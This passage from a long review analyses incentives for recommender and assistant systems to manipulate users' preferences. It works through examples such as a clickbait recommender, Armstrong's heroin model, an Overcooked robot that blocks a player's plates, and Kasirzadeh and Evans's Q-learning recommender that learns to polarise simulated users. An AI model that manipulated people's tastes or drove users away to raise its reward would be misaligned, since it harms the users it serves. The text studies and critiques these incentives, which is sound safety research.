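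### Influence that pays only for a while

An incentive can appear at one horizon and disappear at a longer one, despite what the theorem might suggest, because a change that scores well at first may score badly later. Carroll and colleagues work through a case with only two policies, in which the system either does nothing throughout or influences the person throughout. Doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work and scores −10 at each of them. After that the person likes it, but less and less, with scores of 9, 8, 7 and so on that eventually fall below zero.

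| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Doing nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Doing nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Doing nothing |
| 20 | 20 | −11 | Doing nothing |

Influence is optimal only from H = 6 to H = 15. Applied to the first gain alone (k = 2, c = 11, g = 8), the break-even rule would put the start at H = 5. This is one step too early because the gain has already begun to shrink. The rule also doesn't predict that influence stops being optimal after H = 15. A habit that delights someone for a month and then bores them would produce this kind of pattern. An engineer who checked only short and very long horizons would miss the incentive.

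Influencing a user can also increase a system's reward in the short term but reduce it later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and the system gets less reward from then on. A system that plans only one step ahead shows the clickbait, and so makes the user harder to please.

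"Horizon" can mean the length of the whole interaction, or how far ahead the system looks each time it chooses an action in a longer interaction. If the whole interaction lasts one step, the sequence of preference states contains only θ_0, so no policy can affect it. The clickbait problem arises when the user keeps coming back and the system looks only one step ahead each time.

In an invented example, news earns a reward of 2 from an ordinary user and clickbait earns 3, but clickbait leaves the user permanently disillusioned. After that, news earns 1 and clickbait earns nothing. Over ten steps, a system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait once and then news nine times, for a total of 12. Constant news would have earned 20. A system that looks two steps ahead serves news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 and clickbait followed by news earns 4. It replans at every step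 and makes the same choice, so it keeps serving news and postponing the clickbait.

So an incentive to influence people differs from an incentive to make them easier to please. In the clickbait example, the system has only the first incentive, and looking further ahead removes it. In Bob's case, the system gains because he becomes easier to please, and looking further ahead creates the incentive. Making a system look further ahead can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce the other.

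If all reachable preference states are equally easy to satisfy, then g = 0 and the second kind of incentive disappears. The system has no reason to accept even a small loss to change someone's preferences, but it may still change them as a side effect. Suppose a woman's favourite documentaries gradually turn her into a fan of something else, and she is just as easy to satisfy afterwards. If nothing else pleases her as much in the meantime, every optimal policy shows her the documentaries and changes her preferences, although the system gains nothing from the change.

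### When the scores come from behaviour

The calculations so far take the scores in each preference state as given. A system that infers preferences from behaviour has to supply some of these scores itself. Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the chess example, argued in a 2016 post, *Heroin model*, that inferring preferences this way can create an incentive to change people, even if the system believes that it cannot change anyone's preferences.

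In the model, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then does one of five things, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. People forced to take heroin strongly seek more, and people left alone moderately avoid it. The AI assumes people are perfectly rational and their preferences are fixed, but allows for compound preferences, such as "I love heroin if someone has forced it on me, and would mildly rather avoid it otherwise".

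At first the AI knows little about people. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to the person disliking heroin and another 0.45 to them strongly disliking it. Forcing heroin then has an expected value of at most −1.15, and not forcing it at least 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone. Next it learns how people behave. Because it assumes they are rational, only the compound preference fits their behavior. Under that preference, Armstrong scores forcing heroin at 2 and not forcing it at 1, so the AI now forces heroin on the person.

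The AI interprets its action as serving a preference that the person had all along. On the more natural interpretation, it has used heroin to replace the person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Learning more about people has made the AI act worse, and no amount of observation can correct it because, as Armstrong points out, both interpretations predict exactly the same behaviour.

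A commenter in the discussion under *Heroin model* objected that behaviour does not determine the numbers 2 and 1 either. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them. Their later choices show only how they rank the options they then have, and subtracting 1,000 from the utility of each of those options does not change the ranking. Behaviour therefore fits "U1 if forced, U2 if not" and "U1 − 1,000 if forced, U2 if not" equally well, but an AI that holds the first hypothesis may force the heroin, while one that holds the second will not. The constant matters because it applies to only one branch of the compound preference, and the AI chooses between the branches. In a single fixed utility function, it would shift every outcome equally and so do no harm.

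Armstrong agreed that one must put utility functions on a common scale before comparing them, and suggested using the strength of the person's later behaviour, since someone who desperately seeks heroin presumably gets a lot out of it. The commenter replied that desperate seeking might equally show that going without is terrible. Another reader made the same point with an imaginary drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. People who have taken it once will go to great lengths to get more, yet the first dose did them no good. The first commenter added that an addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI could supply. The addict would then be harder to satisfy than before, but the AI would take the frantic searching as a sign of high reward.

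The commenter proposed a different way to fix the scale. Suppose some other event always accompanies the forced heroin, and people can help cause or prevent that event. Trying to cause it shows that they prefer the branch with heroin, and trying to prevent it shows the opposite. If they do neither, the AI should treat both branches as about equally easy to satisfy, which leaves it no incentive to influence them. This replaces a guess about intensity with evidence about whether people want to be changed, which is what matters. But it works only where people see the change coming and have some control over it. Someone who doesn't notice their tastes shifting a little each evening won't try to cause or prevent the change, so the AI would count them as indifferent.

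I think the commenter has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because choices made after a change do not show whether the change was worth making. Later work on the subject also assumes how rewards under different values compare. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who wants to know which career to value and adopts the first parent's answer. They stipulate that valuing banking yields a reward of 10 and valuing medicine a reward of 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. They call a learning process like this *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. If we divided the banker's reward by ten, the child would have no reason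 to prefer either parent.

A deployed system can still have the incentive despite this objection, because it has to use some scale to compare the user before and after the change. A recommender that counts clicks uses clicks as that scale, so if the changed user clicks more often, g is positive and the break-even rule applies. The objection affects only whether the extra clicks amount to extra satisfaction.

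## What makes one set of preferences cheaper to satisfy than another

In the break-even rule, g is the extra reward per step that a system earns after it has changed someone. Bob's g was 90 because Carroll and colleagues chose scores of 10 and 100 for him. On a real service, a gap like this may come from the person, the content on offer, or the system's own weaknesses.

### Sources of the gap

Some tastes have more content available than others, as Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper on recommenders. Suppose a man who uses a video site loves the films of an obscure director who made only nine. Once he has seen them, the site has nothing else he wants as much. If he came to prefer celebrity interviews, the site would have hundreds of new ones for him every week. Even if he enjoyed each interview less than each film, the site could earn more from him because it would not run out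 of them.

The 2022 paper also mentions stronger liking. Someone with a strong preference for one type of content may engage more than someone who is neutral about everything, and Bob's gap is of this type. Similarly, a woman with a mild interest in running might open one running article in five. Once she is training for a marathon, she might open four in five, even though the site publishes no more of them than before.

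Lowering a person's standards can raise their scores even if they don't like anything more than before. After Alice's assistant had soothed her worries about her health, a fast-food dinner no longer fell short of her aims, though it tasted the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe a man, Charlie, whose standards the system can only raise. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims to. At first he aims for two, drinks one, and scores this at −1. The system could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standard two units would have scored 0, but he now scores them at −5, because he still misses his target and he worries more. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore leaves Charlie alone, even though influencing him would get him to drink the two units he originally aimed for.

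A gap can also depend on what the system does well. Suppose a writing assistant produces good comic verse and poor elegies. A user who switches from wanting elegies to wanting comic verse will give it higher scores, even if she likes good comic verse no more than she used to like a good elegy. If the developers improved the elegies enough to close this gap, her change of taste would no longer raise the assistant's scores. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a platform could use a related strategy on video makers, rewarding them for consistency so that the popularity of their videos is easier to predict.

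### Three onions for every plate

Carroll and colleagues work through a gap in opportunity with a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. A person plays with a robot. For each soup, someone has to put three onions in a pot, and someone has to fetch a plate and carry the finished soup to the counter. Each soup adds 25 points to the shared score. The person also prefers one job to the other, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, records how much of her liking goes to onions. Her reward for a step is

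R_θ = Δscore + θ · [she delivers an onion] + (1 − θ) · [she delivers a plate],

where Δscore is the change in the shared score and each bracket equals 1 if she does that job at that step and 0 if she does not.

Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers moves θ to ½(1 + θ), which halves its distance from 1. Each plate moves θ to ½θ, which halves its distance from 0.

Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she cares only about plates. If she carries the plates and the robot handles the onions, she gets 25 points plus 1 for every soup, and θ stays at 0. But the robot can stand in front of the plates. She does not enjoy delivering onions, but she wants the points, so eventually she starts doing it.

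| Onion delivered | θ before | Her score for the onion | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 4th | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 5th | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| 6th | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.984 |

With the robot now carrying the plates, her first soup brings 1.25 points of job satisfaction, more than the 1 point from a plate. The second brings about 2.78, and later soups approach 3. If she carried a single plate after the third onion, it would bring only 0.125 points and cut θ from 0.875 to about 0.44, so the robot does best to carry all the plates itself.

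Her favourite job is worth at most 1 point each time, whether it involves onions or plates, so the whole gain of 2 points per soup comes from the recipe, which needs more onions than plates. If a soup needed only one onion, both tastes would earn 1 point per soup in the long run, and the robot would never recover the total of about 2 points it lost while she was learning to like onions.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the speed of cooking does not affect the reward, so the robot can wait for as long as she holds out. But if the delay meant the pair made one fewer soup, they would lose 26 points, while making n soups her new way gains only about 2n − 2 points over making them the old way. They would need to make fourteen soups the new way to break even, so in a short game the robot should let her have the plates.

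### Steadier choices from the same items

A system can also get more reward from a person who chooses more consistently. Carroll and colleagues (2022) model a user who picks one item from a list, called a *slate*. They use the *logit choice rule*, under which the probability of picking an item worth v to the user is proportional to e^(βv). β measures how consistently the user's choices follow their preferences. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user picks the best item more often.

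Take a slate of two items, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0. The user picks the better one with probability

e^β / (e^β + 1).

The probability of choosing the item worth 1 over the item worth 0 is about 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 4. Because of those item values, these probabilities are also the expected reward per slate. Over 100 identical slates, the expected total is about 98 for the user with β = 4 and 73 for the user with β = 1, although both rank the items the same way.

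A recommender gains from making a user steadier only if the slate contains something the user would rather not pick. If both items were worth 1, both users would yield 1 every time, so a recommender that knew a user's tastes and could fill the slate with favourites would gain nothing from steadiness. The gain is largest when the recommender has a small catalogue or knows little about what the user wants.

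In this model, an engineer with only the choice data also could not tell whether a change had made a user steadier or strengthened their liking for an item, because choices depend only on the product βv. A user with β = 4 and items worth 1 and 0 chooses exactly like a user with β = 1 and items worth 4 and 0. If reward measures value to the user, the first yields about 0.98 per slate and the second about 3.9. If reward counts how often the user picks the better item, they yield the same amount.

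The rule shows that steadier users can be worth more, but it doesn't show that some real tastes make people steadier than others. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 for one preference and 4 for another to create an incentive to make users predictable.

### Does maximising clicks make people predictable?

Predictability also helps the recommender decide what to show, and Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* relies on this benefit. One reader might want politics on nine evenings out of ten, while another wants politics on half of all evenings and sport on the rest, in no pattern the system can detect. If the page has room for one item, the recommender can get a click from the first reader 90% of the time but from the second only 50%. It would gain by making the second reader as predictable as the first.

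Predictable users do not always click more. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives a click-maximising system no reward. Someone who clicks on 60% of items, in no discernible pattern, is harder to predict than someone who clicks on 10%, because the best guess is right 60% of the time for the first and 90% for the second. Yet the first user produces six times as many clicks. A recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions, like the one Krueger and colleagues consider, benefits directly from predictable users, whereas one rewarded for clicks benefits only where predictability leads to more clicks.

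Russell also holds that people with extreme views are more predictable, and so expects click maximisation to polarise users. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) bases the claim about predictability on "common sense". The claim may be true of political content, but people who read every article about steam trains, or the same moderate columnist every morning, are predictable too. The argument supports a pull towards narrow and stable tastes, but further evidence is needed to show that extreme politics is the most profitable of them.

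Fortune (2021) published an argument that consumer choices are becoming harder to predict because shoppers increasingly come across reviews, recommendations and new options just before they decide. A review that praises a feature they had never considered can change what they buy. This is a good objection when the information comes from outside the system, but it is weaker for a social media feed, where the recommender itself selects much of what the user sees just before the next click.

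### Optimisation or by-product

Users could become more predictable without the recommender optimising for it. As a model gets better at predicting what someone likes, it shows them more of it, and the exposure may strengthen the taste. The user is then easier to predict, although nothing in the training rewarded the change. The difference matters when a system gains new ways to act, because one that optimises for predictability will use whichever of them make people more predictable. If the predictability is only a by-product, it may grow, shrink or disappear.

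Hardt and colleagues separate *learning* about people from *steering* them. Write R(a, b) for the average prediction error of model b on the behaviour that people show while the platform is running model a. If the platform replaces a with b, its error becomes

R(b, b) = R(a, b) + [R(b, b) − R(a, b)].

Learning reduces R(a, b), the new model's error on behaviour under the old one. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people behaving differently under the new model, and steering reduces it. Suppose the new model b gets 30% of predictions wrong on the old behaviour but only 20% wrong once it is running. The ten-point drop comes entirely from the change in behaviour.

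Training a model only on past data minimises R(a, b), but a developer who tries out several models on live users and keeps the most accurate minimises the whole sum, and so selects for steering, perhaps unintentionally. Short trials will mostly detect quick effects, so this process could fail to select for models that change users' tastes slowly.

How much a platform can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and colleagues define a platform's *performative power* as the largest average change in users' behaviour that any of its available actions could cause. They prove that this power limits the advantage of steering over learning, as long as small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in prediction error. In their market model, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, especially if it can personalise its decisions, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes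 can end up with none.

A platform can steer someone's behaviour without changing their preferences. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how a platform could predict what a user will do, push the user towards the predicted behaviour, and check whether the prediction came true. If a shop predicts that a man will buy running shoes by Friday and sends him three reminders, he may buy them even though his tastes haven't changed. His purchase makes the shop's predictions look more accurate, but it doesn't make him any easier to please.

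### What the sceptics asked for

In online forums on AI safety, sceptics asked for empirical evidence of Russell's claim. They mostly accepted that a sophisticated enough system would have the incentive, but doubted that existing algorithms were acting on it, since any gain in predictability might be too small to stand out from the noise. They also wanted to distinguish changed preferences from new information, since someone who discovers a channel may click on its later videos without any change in taste. One sceptic asked for randomised trials and observational studies instead of armchair reasoning.

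Other forum members pointed them to work by Krueger and colleagues and to the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Both offer theory and simulations, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

The evidence since then is still indirect. In his 2023 testimony, Russell said that theory and simulations suggest that recommenders make users more predictable, and cited the 2022 paper, which he co-authored. The paper's simulation can show a trained system exploiting differences in predictability, but it cannot show that such differences exist in real users, because its designers built them into the model. Russell added that secrecy at social media companies prevented large-scale experiments on this. In a later statement to senators, he nevertheless listed turning people into "more predictable consumers of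 content" among the risks of current systems.

Research on related questions has not settled the matter. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for the first three ideas in their title as mixed, and complain that researchers define them differently. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomised experiment on Twitter. Compared with a newest-first feed, ranking by engagement amplified hostile political content that users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. The experiment is good evidence about what the algorithm showed people, but it does not show whether their choices became more predictable.

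Researchers could test Russell's mechanism directly by randomly assigning users to a click-maximising feed or a chronological one for several months, then showing both groups the same items and comparing how accurately a model predicts their choices. The items must be the same because a feed that has narrowed to one subject can make users look predictable even if their preferences haven't changed. Until someone does this, the mechanism is plausible for some users and some content, but the claim that it has already reshaped people on a large scale lacks support.

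### Changing users or changing who they are

A platform's average user can become easier to serve without anyone changing, if the people who are hard to serve leave. Krueger and colleagues call a change in the mix of users *covariate shift*, a term from statistics. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. *Concept shift*, also from statistics, is a change in a given user's interests. Seeing a fake news story, for instance, makes people rate it as more accurate, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories later.

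Whether a system gains from losing people depends on how its designers measure success. Suppose a site shows one item a day to each of 100 users. Fifty of them click 90% of the time and fifty click 50% of the time, which makes 70 clicks a day. If forty of the less frequent clickers leave, the site gets 50 clicks a day from 60 users. Its click rate rises from 70% to 83%, even though it gets 20 fewer clicks a day and the remaining users click no more often than before. A recommender rewarded for its click rate would therefore gain by driving those forty users away, while one rewarded for total clicks would gain only if their departure attracted enough new users who clicked more.

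Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of shift into a toy news recommender that they scored on accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever topic it displayed, and each type of user became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Interests and the user base both changed faster when a second training process repeatedly copied the most accurate of several recommenders. Showing articles at all therefore caused some of the change, and selecting for accuracy added more.

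Researchers cannot separate these effects by comparing the average user in January with the average user in December. They have to follow the same individuals, including those who leave. Someone who quits an inflammatory news site may have the same tastes as before but no longer find that the site suits him. The definition of an influence incentive concerns how one person's preferences develop, so it may not cover a platform that becomes more successful by getting rid of the people it serves badly.

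## User tampering: a causal analysis of recommenders and its test

Clicks can rise because a recommender has changed its users or because users who rarely click have left. To tell whether a system gains by changing a particular person, one has to trace how its recommendations lead to reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans do this with a causal diagram in their paper on user tampering, released in 2021 and published in 2023. They then train a simple recommender on simulated users and find that it learns to polarise them.

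### The recommender as a causal diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it with three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, is something the system chooses. A chance node, a circle, is a variable the system does not choose directly, such as whether a user is bored. A reward node, a diamond, is a quantity the system tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or reward node means one variable may affect another. An arrow into a decision node means the system can observe the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. Arrows cannot form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a new node for each time step.

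Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with the obvious diagram for a recommender. At step x, the system observes a state, S_x, which records recent recommendations and clicks, and makes a recommendation, A_x. S_x and A_x together determine the probabilities of the next state, S_{x+1}. The reward, R_x, depends on both S_x and S_{x+1}, because comparing them shows whether the user clicked on the latest item.

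According to this diagram, two users with the same record are equally likely to click on the next item. The two students who had clicked on the same three articles are a counterexample. Kasirzadeh and Evans call them Alice and Bob (not the Alice and Bob of Carroll and colleagues). Only Alice had clicked because she was interested in politics, so the diagram needs a node for something the recommender does not record.

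That node is θ^T_x, which stands for any interests the user has at step x that past behaviour does not reveal. An arrow runs from θ^T_x to S_{x+1}, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from A_x to θ^T_{x+1}, because what people read can change what interests them. Interests also carry over from one step to the next and may depend on the user's whole past. The T stands for the transition function, because the user's interests help determine what happens next. They do not alter the rule that awards a point per click, which is why Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward-function tampering.

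With the new node in place, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. The intended path is

A_x → S_{x+1} → R_x,

in which the system shows the user something they like and gets a click. The other path runs through the user's interests:

A_x → θ^T_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}.

In this path, today's recommendation changes the user's interests, which changes the probability of a click on the next recommendation. Longer paths pass through several changes in interests before they reach a reward. None of these paths reaches R_x, the reward for the present recommendation, so a recommender that considers only the immediate click gains nothing by changing the user's interests.

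The path also remains under some changes to the design. To model a recommender rewarded for time spent on an article as well as clicks, Kasirzadeh and Evans add another hidden variable for how the user responds, but the arrows into and out of θ^T stay the same.

### When a path amounts to an incentive

Everitt and colleagues call the relevant notion an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one over a variable X if it can affect its reward by way of X. More exactly, let U be the total reward and let d be some decision the system could make. U_{X_d} is the total reward if X alone took the value it would have had under d, while everything else stayed as the system's actual decision left it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the system observes,

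E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

In an invented example, a site shows a user two items. The first can be an election article or a cat video, and the second is always an election article. The user clicks on the first item with probability 0.3 if it is the article and 0.5 if it is the video. Seeing the article first raises the probability of a click on the second item from 0.3 to 0.8. The site gets an average of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks if it starts with the article and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if it starts with the video, so the best policy starts with the article. If the site showed the article first but the user had the interests that the video would have left them with, the total would fall to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Since 0.6 differs from 1.1, the site has an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests.

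A control incentive differs from the influence incentive defined by Carroll and colleagues, which is present when every optimal policy moves people away from the inaction baseline. Suppose the site counts only clicks on the first item, and the user prefers the election article anyway. Showing the article changes the user's interests, but the site earns nothing from the change, so there can be an influence incentive without a control incentive. There can also be a control incentive without an influence incentive. The recommender that looked two steps ahead served news because clickbait would have disillusioned the user. It had a control incentive on the user's interests, and it earned more by leaving them unchanged.

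An earlier notion, the intervention incentive, counted every variable that a system would benefit from setting at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this includes variables the system cannot affect. For example, a recommender might earn more if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it cannot change the opinions they arrived with. The control incentive covers only variables that the system's decision can affect.

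Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram shows whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. Without such a path, there can be no incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a variable that the agent influences but that does not affect its reward. If there is a path, the incentive may still be absent, depending on the numbers. In the earlier election example, if reading about the election did not change the user's interests, the incentive would vanish even though the diagram stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues also note that the method does not show how strong an incentive is.

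Kasirzadeh and Evans state the rule more loosely and treat the path itself as showing that the incentive is present. Their diagram also has a decision at every step, whereas the theorem covers only a single decision. This second problem is easier to fix, because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, as Everitt and colleagues suggest for Markov decision processes.

### Learnable and exploited

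Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable if it can do so and the influence raises its expected reward. They call user tampering *learnable* when a recommender has an instrumental goal to influence the user's interests, θ^T_t, at one or more steps.

They define *exploiting* user tampering by comparing the recommender's learned policy, π, with π′, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later interests. The recommender exploits user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state.

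A recommender that can learn to tamper with its users may not do so. It may never try the sequence of recommendations that would change someone, its training may stop too early, or it may find another policy that gets almost as much reward. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a trained system pursues.

The path through the user's interests also doesn't show that tampering is learnable. The influence must also raise expected reward, which depends on how people's interests respond and how much more people click once their interests have changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that learnable tampering is almost universal among leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning, but their diagram supports only the weaker claim that nearly all such recommenders could have this incentive.

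The definition of exploitation has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to satisfy. A difference in one state is enough, and the recommender in the experiment has about 1.6 million states in which it must choose. Many of these will hardly ever come up in training, so two training runs in the same world would almost certainly produce policies that differ in at least one. A system could also satisfy the definition just by keeping up with users whose interests had changed, or by avoiding content that would spoil their interest. A more useful test would be whether π sacrifices clicks to cause a change that increases later clicks.

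### Thirty political articles

In the experiment, a recommender shows a simulated user 30 items, one at a time. Each item comes from one of three sources, one consistently left-wing, one consistently centrist and one consistently right-wing. The recommender gets one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so clicks at the end count for nearly as much as clicks at the start. The recommender is trained on five types of user, who begin with these probabilities of clicking.

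| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These three probabilities make up θ^T, which the recommender does not observe. Its only data are how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

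Kasirzadeh and Evans also include a rule for polarisation. Each time a left-wing user is shown a right-wing item, the probability that they click on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor, p, whose average is above 1. The same happens to right-wing users who are shown left-wing items. The main text caps these probabilities at 0.75 so that users don't click on everything from their own side, but the appendix formula caps them at 1. Nothing else changes a user's interests. Opposing items do not make anyone less likely to click on the other sources, so under this rule a user can only become easier to please.

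The recommender learns by *tabular Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the system takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry a little way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Commercial systems usually replace the table with a neural network, which is called deep Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, while a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more.

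The proof does not strictly apply here, because it requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future, and the recommender's counts leave out the order of events. Five clicks on left-wing items are better evidence of a user's original tastes if they came before a run of right-wing items than after it, but the counts can be the same in both cases.

After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender went through three phases:

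- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing items, and so found out what kind of user it had.
- During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more likely to click on left-wing ones.
- For the second half it showed mainly left-wing items and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the rule does not affect, it mostly recommended what that user already liked. The three phases also appeared with four users not used in training: an extreme user and an "anti-centrist" on each side. This shows that the policy carries over to other starting probabilities, though the new users followed the same polarisation rule.

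The second phase can increase total clicks. Suppose p is always 1.1 and the system already knows that the user is the strong left user. Showing 30 left-wing items would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing items first would get only 0.7 clicks from those items, but would raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 items would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95. By the break-even rule, with k = 7, c = 0.3 and g = 0.35, raising the probability to the cap increases total clicks at any horizon above 13.

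If p were always 1.02, showing the first right-wing item would still lose 0.3 clicks. It would raise the probability of a click on each of the 29 remaining items by 0.008, a total gain of 0.23 clicks, so the system would get more clicks by never showing it. Whether tampering is worthwhile therefore depends on a number that the simulation's designers chose.

### The comparison that is missing

Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the learned policy with two others. One recommends at random. The other, a crude version of a standard method called a multi-armed bandit, recommends at random for the first ten items and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The bandit received about as much reward as the learned policy.

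Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because a policy not aimed at polarising users was available with little or no loss of reward, yet the recommender kept converging on one that was when they retrained it several times. This is a fair point about the training method. But the small difference in reward also means that the experiment offers little evidence that tampering greatly increases reward, even in an environment designed to reward it.

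However, the baseline does not show how much reward a recommender would get without tampering. About three of its ten random items come from the side opposed to the user. With p at 1.1, three such items would raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.4 to 0.53 before the baseline stops choosing at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the baseline may polarise users by chance, but they do not separate the reward this produces from the rest.

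The paper's definition calls for a different comparison, with a policy trained on users whom recommendations don't change. The paper reports no such policy. Training one would be easy, since it only requires setting p to 1 and running the same public code. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times with each kind of user, to see whether policies trained on different kinds differ more than policies trained on the same kind. They could then run the policy trained on unchanging users on users who do change, and measure how many clicks tampering adds.

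Even so, the evidence that the recommender exploits the polarising rule is strong. After it has had time to find out what left-wing users like, the recommender shows them a long run of items that they click on one time in ten. Shortly afterwards, it switches to the source that those items have made more attractive. If recommendations changed nobody, a few such items might be useful for learning about the user, but a long run would be hard to explain. The contrast with the centrist also supports this interpretation. The missing comparison mainly leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

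### A deep-learning version

Kasirzadeh and Evans hoped that others would repeat the experiment with deep Q-learning. The closest attempt is Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which built on the 2021 version of their paper. Sparr placed users and articles on a political scale from −1 to 1. An article close to a user's position pulls the user towards it, and one more than 1 unit away pushes the user away. Users who are often bored by their recommendations may leave for good. Sparr trained three recommenders that differed only in which clicks earned a point. The thesis tested them on 1,000 simulated users, along with a random recommender and a hand-written one that tried different sources and then stuck to the most popular.

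| Recommender | Share of items clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trained on all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Trained on far-left and far-right clicks | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Trained on clicks near the centre | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The recommender trained on all clicks gathered users around two positions, at about −0.5 and 0.25, rather than at the extremes, and by the end no far-right users were left. Sparr notes that one could still call this polarisation, because the average distance between users grew. The recommender trained on far-left and far-right clicks moved most users to about −0.8 or 0.8, often by first showing them moderate content until they were more engaged with the platform. It lost nearly half the users who began in the centre.

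The two simulations differ in what makes people click. In Sparr's, the probability of a click depends on how close the article is to the user's position. An extremist offered extreme articles clicks no more often than a moderate offered moderate ones, so polarising users would not make them easier to please. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more by construction. Sparr's recommender had the same kind of causal path through users' beliefs to its later reward, and it could push people to the extremes, but doing so would not have increased its reward unless only extreme clicks counted. This supports the earlier point that a path in the diagram does not establish whether tampering increases reward.

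### Does opposing content polarise people?

The rule at the centre of the experiment combines the claim that seeing the other side's content strengthens people's own views with the claim that people with stronger views click more on content from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on research on the first claim.

Their main source is a field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. For a month, participants on Twitter saw messages from the other side, selected by a bot. As *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) notes, Republicans became substantially more conservative, but the shift among Democrats was not statistically significant. The simulation applies the effect equally to both sides.

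Other field experiments mostly point the other way. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. According to *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025), following outlets from the other side for two months made people less hostile towards that side but didn't change their political opinions. The paper also describes an experiment in which regular Fox News viewers watched CNN for a month. Their attitudes became more moderate on the topics they had seen covered, but the effect faded within two months.

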